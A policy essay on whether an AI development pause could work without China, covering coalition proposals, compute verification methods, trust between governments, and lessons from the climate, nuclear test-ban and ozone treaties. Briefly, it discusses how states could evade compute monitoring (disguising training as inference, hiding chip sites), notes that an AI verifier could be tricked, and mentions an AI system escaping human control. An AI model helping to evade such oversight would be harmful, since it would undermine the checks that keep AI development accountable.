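In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate AI safety rules, share chips among members and deny them to adversaries. It would grow by increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out, and countries "less naturally aligned" could join if they met its standards. Countries outside the coalition could not block it, but it would coordinate testing and regulation, not a pause. Its members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. That condition is close to a demand that the Chinese government change its political system, so the coalition is a poor way to get China in particular to participate.

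Scher and colleagues propose adding commitments over time rather than adding countries. In their illustrative sequence, the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels, tell each other each year where their large data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The incident channel announced in September 2026 would fit into the early steps.

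Each step gives both governments some evidence about the other before they take a larger risk, and either government can refuse the next step without undoing the previous ones. The drawback is that the process takes time. If Amodei is right about how quickly AI is speeding up its own development, the systems the two countries meant to prevent could be built while they are still exchanging lists of data centres.

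The United States could also pause first for a fixed period and resume if China had not joined by the end of it. This is close to Lifland's proposal. If the United States had an eight-month lead and China continued at its normal pace, a three-month pause would reduce the lead to five months. That loss would be real but limited, and Beijing would learn more about American intentions from the pause than from a conditional promise.

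### Why the condition needs verification

A promise to pause if China does is worth little unless others can check whether China has paused, because otherwise they would have to take China's word for it.

The checks have to continue after the pause begins, because each side also needs to know when it is free to resume. Nuclear treaties set terms for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which allowed either country to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia suspended its part in START's successor in 2023, alleging that the United States was not complying.

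How quickly inspectors must find a breach depends on which country is cheating. Suppose both countries freeze development with the United States eight months ahead. If China cheats at full speed, it needs eight months to catch up, and longer if it has to work in secret with fewer chips, so the United States has some months to detect the breach. If the United States cheats, its lead grows from the first day, so China has reason to demand stricter checks than the United States needs. Americans who doubt that China would accept inspection seldom consider this possibility.

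How targeted a pause can be also depends on what can be verified. It is easy to confirm that a data centre is switched off, but much harder to confirm that a running one is serving customers and not training a new model. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because only the crudest limits could be checked.

### What inspectors could check

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a complete system would involve. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips.

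Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and divide the task into three parts: watching the chips in declared sites, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They consider only the technical feasibility of each part, not law, commerce or sovereignty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses how ready each kind of check is, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) does the same for ways of locating chips. The table combines their judgments with IFP's.

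| What to check | How | What it would miss | How ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Satellite images and electricity records | Sites smaller than about 10,000 H100s, and some larger ones that a government hides | Satellites work now, without the other country's consent |
| New chips | Tracking from factory to data centre | Chips already sold | Feasible because few companies make the key parts |
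| Location of chips | Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | What the chip is doing | New |
| Training runs | Power meters, and rerunning samples of declared work | Disguised work, and anything at undeclared sites | Mostly not yet working prototypes |
| Laboratories | Resident inspectors and visits | Work elsewhere or between visits | Usable now, but labour-intensive |

Hidden chips are the weakest point in verifying a pause. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for finding data centres detected every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

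Chip sales records can help researchers look for hidden AI sites. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

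A hidden site matters more when the limit is lower. If each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a rough figure for training, 10,000 hidden chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit at 10^27, which would take 10,000 chips about eight years to reach and 100,000 chips nine or ten months. A high limit is therefore far easier to police, but it leaves more of the dangerous work legal.

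The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what a run of 10^24 achieves today. IFP suggests the drop may be tenfold a year, which would shorten this to two years. A pause that only limited large training runs would slowly stop working, so the draft also bans research that makes training more efficient.

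A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large runs, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop new methods. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside the riskiest organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers between them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds a review of training on monitored chips, to see whether developers are using new methods. This review would keep forbidden methods out of the largest declared data centres but could not cover secret ones.

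Inside declared sites, inspectors must tell training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Training tends to draw power in large, coordinated peaks, so a simple power meter may detect it. IFP calls it an open question whether this would work against a company that disguised its training as inference. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work. A trusted AI system could examine the other side's records and report only whether a breach had occurred, but the side hosting it might find ways to trick it.

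Both governments would also have to trust the equipment used to verify a pause. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there, so Beijing is unlikely to accept verification that relies on American chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The record would help show that a country had declared all its work, but it would not show whether that work was allowed.

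IFP does not describe any of the technologies on its list as mature, and says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It wants the American government and industry to set up a consortium, lend researchers real AI hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. If a deal came before the tools were ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking, as they did for nuclear treaties.

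Whether governments could verify a pause depends on its scope and length. They could probably use satellites, spies and resident inspectors to police a crude halt to the largest training runs for a year or two, but nobody could yet police a permanent ban on small runs and research with much confidence.

### Who would trust whom

Americans who doubt that China would comply often point first to its regulators, who answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. No Chinese regulator could be expected to expose a secret programme that the leadership wanted.

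The Ant case also shows that Beijing can stop a giant company almost overnight. Regulatory independence matters most when the leadership is willing to comply but lower officials are not. During the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province could protect a prized AI laboratory in the same way. Foreign inspectors would then help Beijing as well as Washington. China already admits international inspectors to some civil nuclear sites.

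If the leadership itself decided to cheat, neither independent regulators nor central inspection teams would help, and outsiders would have to find the evidence. The draft treaty lets either country request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the request needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so the suspected country could block it. The draft's inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. That rule is safer, but it would be hard to copy in a council with only two members.

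Secrecy is a problem on both sides. American companies hold back their strongest models, and the Pentagon runs AI on classified networks that it would not open to Chinese inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Scher and colleagues propose letting each country run its own verification and receive all the information the treaty's technical body collects. They admit that the inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement.

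Some of the evidence needed to verify a pause would be in other countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is true, a pause signed only by the United States and China would need Thai cooperation to work. It would also mean American officials were able to trace where a Chinese company trained its best model, which is mildly encouraging for verification.

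China has its own reasons to doubt American commitments. The United States signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and, citing Russian violations, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so an AI agreement made quickly would probably rest on the president's authority alone, and the next president could drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's order on AI.

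The American proposals give China further reason for distrust. The chip controls in Amodei's September essay are one example. IFP proposes a verification plan alongside measures that it thinks might extend the American lead to more than two years. It also wants intelligence agencies to target Chinese laboratory executives and regulators. A Chinese official who read the whole proposal could reasonably wonder whether inspectors would be looking for breaches or for secrets.

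IFP's measures are compatible, since states have long spied on countries with which they had treaties. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's remote monitoring. But combining spying with verification makes it harder to persuade Beijing that verification is meant to make a deal possible.

Better inspection would do little to stop a government from openly withdrawing. The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. But North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and the United States and China are far harder to coerce. Scher and colleagues mention the stronger option of switches that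 would let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters, but neither military seems likely to agree to that.

### Telling a sincere condition from a polite refusal

Supporting a pause "only if China joins" can be an offer or a way of saying no. Someone who is sure that China will refuse can set this condition and sound reasonable without risking a pause. The wording is the same either way, so only what the speaker does next can show which is meant.

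Anyone who sincerely supports a pause on the condition that China joins should be able to produce a draft agreement that specifies which training must stop, for how long, who would check, what China would get in return and what would end it. Without these details, Beijing has nothing to accept, and the supporter can later say that China has not really joined. Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft without any government's help, so difficulty is a poor excuse for not having one.

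There should also be a negotiator with authority to discuss the text, because the condition cannot be met if no official may raise the subject. Washington and Beijing already have an official AI dialogue, and a president who wanted a conditional pause could add it to the agenda.

Spending on verification is stronger evidence, but this depends on the kind of verification. Checks on the location of chips also help the United States enforce its export controls, so a government might fund them with no interest in a pause. A government would have little reason to fund methods that let Chinese inspectors examine American data centres unless it expected an agreement, or at least wanted to make one possible.

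By these tests, Amodei's condition was somewhere in between in early December 2026. He called for an attempt, and Anthropic had already slowed some of its own work and admitted outside evaluators, which someone looking for an excuse would have little reason to do. But the condition, as The Express Tribune and Betz report it, has no terms that China could accept or reject. In June he promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing models and job losses. A similar promise to fund verification between the two countries would be good evidence that he means it.

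Amodei cannot appoint a negotiator, and the American government has not adopted his condition. Most politicians who cite China as the reason not to pause have not said they would pause if China did. The same tests apply to the Chinese government, which has not published terms for a pause either.

The two governments could test each other without agreeing to stop anything. Each could open one large data centre to the other's inspectors for a few months and let them try to work out what the chips there were doing. A refusal by either government would be informative.

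## Earlier agreements that faced the same objection

American politicians predicted that China would stay out of agreements on nuclear tests in 1963 and greenhouse gases in 1997, and the negotiators of a 1987 treaty on the ozone layer had the same worry. Each time the forecast was correct at first, but the agreements had very different results.

### Climate: Kyoto and Paris

In 1992 governments signed a climate convention with voluntary goals, which most of them missed. In Berlin in 1995 they agreed to negotiate binding limits for industrial countries by the end of 1997, with no new commitments for the other 129 members, including China.

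Two American senators objected to the exemption: Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. In the debate, published in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Byrd spoke of China's "steadfast refusal" to bind its own industry. He expected China's coal use to more than double between 1995 and 2015. Hagel forecast that China would pass the United States as the largest source of greenhouse gases by 2015.

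On 25 July 1997 the U.S. Senate adopted the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (*Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). *S. Res. 98* (1997) advised against signing any treaty that set greenhouse gas limits for industrial countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing ones in the same period. It also advised against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed President Clinton what kind of treaty the Senate would not approve.

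The two sponsors wanted different things. Byrd thought that humans were probably warming the planet and wanted China inside the treaty. He would have accepted modest first commitments that took account of each country's level of development. Hagel doubted that there was a problem to solve and questioned the need for a treaty. A Chinese promise might have won Byrd's vote, but probably not Hagel's. The 95 to 0 vote therefore doesn't distinguish senators who sincerely wanted China included from those who would have opposed the treaty anyway.

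Hagel also argued that a treaty without China would do harm. He quoted a draft study for the Energy Department, which found that limits on six heavy industries would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement.

Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, told his colleagues that several senators, including Hagel, had joined the American delegation to Kyoto that December. The protocol that negotiators agreed there still set no limits on developing countries' emissions. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President Bush rejected it, citing both the exemption for China and India and the cost to the American economy. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* attributes the protocol's failure to its breach of the Senate's conditions. Heritage is a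 conservative think tank that wanted the same test applied to the next treaty, and its account does not separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of the cost.

Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol without the United States. It took effect in 2005, after countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrial world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, so it could not block the treaty alone, but its absence made membership harder for others to defend. When Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, its environment minister complained that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China.

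China joined Kyoto in 2002 without a limit on its emissions, and it earned money by selling credits for emission cuts to richer countries. Its carbon dioxide emissions passed those of the United States in about 2006, nine years earlier than Hagel had expected, and by 2014 they were almost twice as large. So the senators were right about where China's emissions were heading. No one knows whether China would have accepted a modest limit in 1997, because the Berlin agreement had ruled out asking for one.

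In November 2014 Xi Jinping and President Obama jointly announced climate targets. According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from growing by around 2030 and get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. AMWA, an association of American water utilities, noted that China had never before agreed to a peak in its emissions. The two countries produced over a third of the world's emissions, and Perciasepe (2014), in *Bob Perciasepe's statement on US-China climate announcement*, expected other countries to follow their example. Almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

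By then, China had its own reasons to act. It was richer, its cities had severe coal pollution, and it led the world in making solar panels. The terms had also changed, because Paris let each country choose its own target. China's target allowed its emissions to grow for about 16 more years. That would have failed the Senate's test, which required commitments in the same period, and Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate.

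The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. China, whose participation the senators had doubted, has stayed in throughout.

### Nuclear testing: the 1963 treaty

The Kennedy administration knew that China was working on a nuclear bomb and expected it to reject any ban on testing. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test-ban treaty. The following month Kennedy told his National Security Council that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful". Both remarks come from declassified records used in Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

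Kennedy kept pursuing the treaty and looked for ways to force China to comply. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ran from propaganda to blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon, but warned that China might not keep its word if it were coerced into signing. In July Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or let the Americans do so. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained", and Time's *Cold War* reports that he thought a Chinese bomb was "a long time" away. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

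The Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty went ahead without China because the negotiators had narrowed it. Khrushchev refused all inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, so the ban left out underground tests and covered only those in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, which each side could detect from a distance. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, said that it banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police". He added that the United States could withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake, and that other nations' tests could never offset American forces. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

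China responded to the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 31 July 1963 by proposing to destroy all nuclear weapons and calling for a conference of heads of government to discuss the proposal (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). It tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), published that day, the government called the treaty "a big fraud" that protected the monopoly of the three countries that had negotiated it. It also pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since the treaty.

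This complaint resembles what Chinese newspapers wrote about Amodei's slowdown plan, and in 1963 it was well founded. Kennedy had told his council that the negotiations were mainly meant to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. Wang (2020) argues in a thesis that the Americans exploited the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing to stifle China's nuclear programme.

Rusk's forecast that a Chinese test would destroy the treaty was wrong. In *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, Johnson (1964) announced that American instruments had detected the explosion and said that nobody should overestimate its military significance. He also promised to keep supporting the treaty, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. Four days after the test, the Soviet ambassador suggested extending the ban to underground tests, and Rusk replied that this would need adequate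 verification (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation*, 1964).

The US government had reason to be calm about a Chinese bomb. In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could strike China and China could not strike back. Kennedy probably never saw his report.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did a great deal for public health even though China did not join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. The average dose of radiation from fallout fell from about 130 microsieverts a year in 1963 to about 10 in recent years, according to the reference site Nuclear Power. China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, but those tests accounted for only about a twentieth of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests. The treaty did much less to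 slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

The prospect of a Chinese bomb also gave the Americans a reason to seek a second agreement, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk said in late 1963 that China accounted for 95% of American interest in such a treaty, according to the National Security Archive. Governments concluded the treaty in 1968, again without China.

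China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. It accepted limits on testing once it had built the weapons that the tests were for. It suspended all testing on 30 July 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban that September, immediately after the United States. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, Beijing explained the suspension partly by saying that thirty years of effort had produced an effective force for self-defence. China has never signed the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, though the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says that it now abides by the terms.

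### Ozone: the 1987 Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, rich countries used most of the CFCs. Negotiators expected China and India to stay out of an agreement because both had few refrigerators and planned to make many more. Neither signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

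The Montreal Protocol itself dealt with this. Within a year after it took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs followed. Companies therefore had little to gain by moving factories to non-member countries, which was the danger Hagel later raised about climate. Poorer countries that joined got ten extra years to comply.

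The Montreal Protocol asked less of developing countries than of the United States, as the Kyoto Protocol later did, yet the Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to 0. Cost explains much of why the Senate accepted Montreal but opposed Kyoto, since the CFC industry was small compared with coal and oil. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. The United States had also banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, without waiting for other countries.

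China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol without money and technology. In London in June 1990, its members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of complying, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if the two joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The timing suggests that the money mattered more than the restrictions on trade with non-members, which had been in the treaty since 1987. But those restrictions began to apply only in 1990, so the timing can't fully separate the two effects.

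The payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma show how such measures work. A country gets 5 if it stays out while others hold back, and 4 if it joins them. Suppose that losing trade with every other country would reduce an outsider's payoff by 3, and losing trade with some of them would reduce it proportionately less. If members account for a share m of world trade, staying out is worth 5 − 3m, so joining is better once m exceeds one third. If members also pay newcomers 0.5, joining is better once m exceeds one sixth. Each new member lowers the payoff from staying out, which can lead more countries to join, as with the rioters in Granovetter's crowd.

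China largely stopped producing CFCs in 2007, more than two years before its deadline. In 2018, however, American scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, mainly from Shandong and Hebei, the provinces whose officials had disabled pollution monitors. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists were able to detect the breach from outside China, but it took them years.

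### What decided the outcomes, and where AI differs

The table sets the conditions in the three cases beside those for a pause in frontier AI in late 2026.

| | Climate | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did China's conduct matter? | Greatly, as it became the largest emitter | Little for fallout | Little at first, greatly if its demand grew | Greatly for military rivalry, less for accidents in American laboratories |
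| Did joining pay? | Only on terms that allowed growth | Not until it had its own weapons | Yes, through trade and funding | Nobody has made an offer |
| Could outsiders see a breach? | Roughly, from fuel use | Yes, at a distance | Yes, after some years | At large sites only |

**How much China's conduct matters.** Fallout adds up across tests, so a treaty that stopped the biggest testers removed most of it. With AI, a single system escaping human control might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the American and Chinese programmes each have an independent 10% chance of causing one in a given year. The combined chance is 19%, and an American pause would cut it to 10%. That reduction is worth having, but a world that still runs a 10% risk each year is much less safe than one with a twentieth of the fallout.

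The 1963 treaty also pushed nuclear testing underground, where it did less damage. But a pause limited to large, visible training runs might push AI work into smaller or hidden sites, where it could be just as dangerous.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and a country could escape the restrictions by joining. The United States has similar leverage over China, which needs advanced chips. But US chip controls apply to China whatever it does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to join a pause. To make the controls an incentive, the United States would have to loosen them if China joined.

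Governments built and tested every nuclear weapon, so three of them could end their own atmospheric tests by deciding to. Private companies do most of the work on frontier AI, so a government would first have to restrict its own companies. Companies can help, as DuPont did in the ozone case. It was the market leader and supported limits on everyone, which is roughly Amodei's position. But DuPont could expect to sell a replacement for CFCs, whereas a company that stops developing AI models can sell only the ones it already has. Still, a few AI companies are far easier to restrict than all the users of coal and oil, whom climate agreements have to reach.

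**The value of being first.** CFCs gave no country power over another. China was only the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, but it still got the deterrent it wanted, and the United States was far enough ahead to tolerate its first test. If the first country to build much stronger AI gains a lasting advantage, as Chen and Li argued in People's Daily, neither country could so easily tolerate the other continuing development. But if Kyle Chan is right that Beijing expects to catch up whoever builds it first, the nuclear case is a better guide, and a limited agreement might survive a holdout.

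The remaining difference is that China took years to act in each of these cases, while the American lead in AI is a matter of months. China joined the Montreal Protocol after almost four years. It announced when its emissions would peak 17 years after the Senate's climate resolution, and it stopped nuclear testing 33 years after the first test ban.

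## Forecast, self-fulfilling forecast or untested forecast

The climate, test-ban and ozone treaties went ahead, so people could eventually see whether China joined. No government has paused frontier AI development, so nobody has seen how China would respond. The forecast that China would not join could be an ordinary forecast, a self-fulfilling one or an untested one.

The forecast that China would not join a pause may be accurate, in which case China would have refused whatever anyone in the West believed. It may be a self-fulfilling forecast, which was false at first but came true because people believed it and acted on it. Or it may be an untested forecast, because accepting it prevents the event that would have shown whether it was right.

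### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the idea of the self-fulfilling forecast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he imagined a sound bank that was rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rushed to take out their money, the bank did not have enough cash to pay them all, and it failed. Merton called the rumour "a false definition of the situation" and said that the behaviour it provokes "makes the originally false conception come true".

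Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White American trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Black workers who could not get union jobs then took the jobs of strikers. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them.

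That case is closer to the China objection than the bank is, because people left a group out of a coalition, believing it would not cooperate. Unions tested this forecast by letting the group in.

Other scholars have renamed the idea several times, as Biggs (2011) recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. The philosopher Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped bring it about. Merton also described the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. The ozone treaty may be an example, since the expectation that China would stay out led to terms that helped draw it in.

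People who raise the participation objection often confuse the forecast that a pause will fail with the forecast that China would refuse an equal offer. If Western governments believe that China would refuse, they make no offer, no pause happens, and the forecast of failure comes true. But their belief doesn't make it true that China would have refused. Similarly, a depositor who joined the run on Merton's bank was right that it would fail but wrong about its finances.

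The belief could make China unwilling only if it changed how the West treats China and that treatment then changed China's mind. This longer causal chain needs its own evidence.

A forecaster can also be accurate without knowing which kind of forecast she has made. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a public forecast and still be right. Suppose that if the US government puts the chance of a joint pause at 3%, it makes no offer and keeps tightening its chip controls, and the chance really is 3%. Suppose also that if it puts the chance at 30%, it drafts terms, funds inspection research and offers to relax the controls, and the chance really is 30%. The government would be right in either case, but it could not tell from that success that the other forecast would have been right too.

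### The missile gap

The best-known case of a mistaken forecast that drove an arms build-up began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The real number was probably four, and the United States had more.

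Even after the correction, Kennedy's government deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, although its leaders had other reasons to build them, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. So the forecast of a Soviet lead was false when people made it, and acting on it probably helped to produce the race they feared.

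In early 2019 *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report on American attitudes to AI, similarly warned that exaggerating China's AI capability could worsen tensions. It cited an estimate that China's capability was about half of America's. The comparison with missiles has weakened since then, because Chinese models have come within months of American ones and outsiders can test them. The uncertain part of the China objection is whether China's leaders would agree to a pause. Unlike the number of Soviet launchers, which satellites could count, this can be learned only by making them an offer.

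### Does the belief lower Western support?

The belief that China will not join can stop Western countries from pausing only if it first reduces people's support for a pause. The best experiments on this kind of effect are about climate policy.

For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022), Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain in April 2019 whether they approved of a carbon tax. They told some, chosen at random, that their own country would introduce it, and others that other major economies would do so too. Support was 53% in the first group and 59% in the second. They also told some people that experts expected the tax to prevent most of the damage from climate change, and others that it would prevent only a little. Among people told "most", support rose from 57% to 62% when other countries took part. Among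 people told "only a little", other countries taking part made almost no difference.

If this carries over to AI, people who doubt that a pause would make AI much safer will not care whether China joins. Persuading people that China would take part would win over only those who already think a pause would work.

Direct questions suggest an even smaller role for other countries. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, in which 79% wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less. Only 21% wanted to do just as much as others did. They also averaged nine American surveys from 2002 to 2013:

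- 80% wanted to cut emissions whatever other countries did
- 7% did not want to cut them at all
- 4% would cut them only if other industrial countries did
- 9% would cut them only if developing countries such as China did too

So China's participation was the deciding factor for about one in eleven Americans, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 to demand commitments from developing countries. Senators either cared far more about this condition than voters did or found it more politically useful.

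People may say that other countries' actions don't affect their views when they do, and Tingley and Tomz's own experiment suggests this. They asked 708 Americans what the United States should do in five situations, from a large rise in other countries' fossil fuel use to a large fall. They scored the answers from −100 (burn much more) to 100 (burn much less). The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones, and it did not fall when they burned more. Just over half of the sample gave the same answer every time, and 23% consistently followed the other countries' lead. The respondents were online volunteers, and more than half were Democrats.

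In this experiment, restraint abroad encouraged Americans but a lack of restraint did not discourage them. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found much the same in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, when they asked about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States to choose between possible climate agreements. Americans strongly preferred agreements that included China, and those who were told that China was burning more coal became keener to include it. Support for the most popular agreement stayed above 75% whatever people learned about other countries. The Chinese respondents hardly reacted to other countries' conduct, though most misread a chart showing that China's coal use had risen. In a later paper, *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer concluded that other countries' behaviour does matter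 to the public, "but in a contingent manner".

Another result is a problem for anyone who favours a conditional pause. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries, which found that one government's pledge made people elsewhere want their own government to do more only when the pledge was unconditional. An offer to pause if China pauses protects the country that makes it, but it may win little goodwill abroad. Unconditional steps by a country or company, such as Anthropic's delay, might win more, if people in China believe they are real.

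Climate may be a poor guide to AI, where China's absence probably has a larger effect. A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces warming a little, but one that pauses AI alone may fear giving a rival a military advantage. That fear is a reason to oppose the policy rather than just support it less.

### What polls on AI add

Most American polls on AI have asked about safety and speed, or about safety and the lead over China. Gallup ran its poll with SCSP, the think tank that reported on distillation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers an Associated Press poll, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*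 (Goddard, 2026) summarises one by Politico. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning polling group, asked the same question before and after people had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Poll | What people chose between or agreed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
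| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China | A majority agreed |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind | Split, though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% said it is |
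| America's New Majority Project | Developing AI as quickly as possible, after considering a Chinese lead | 33%, up 14 from the first time of asking |

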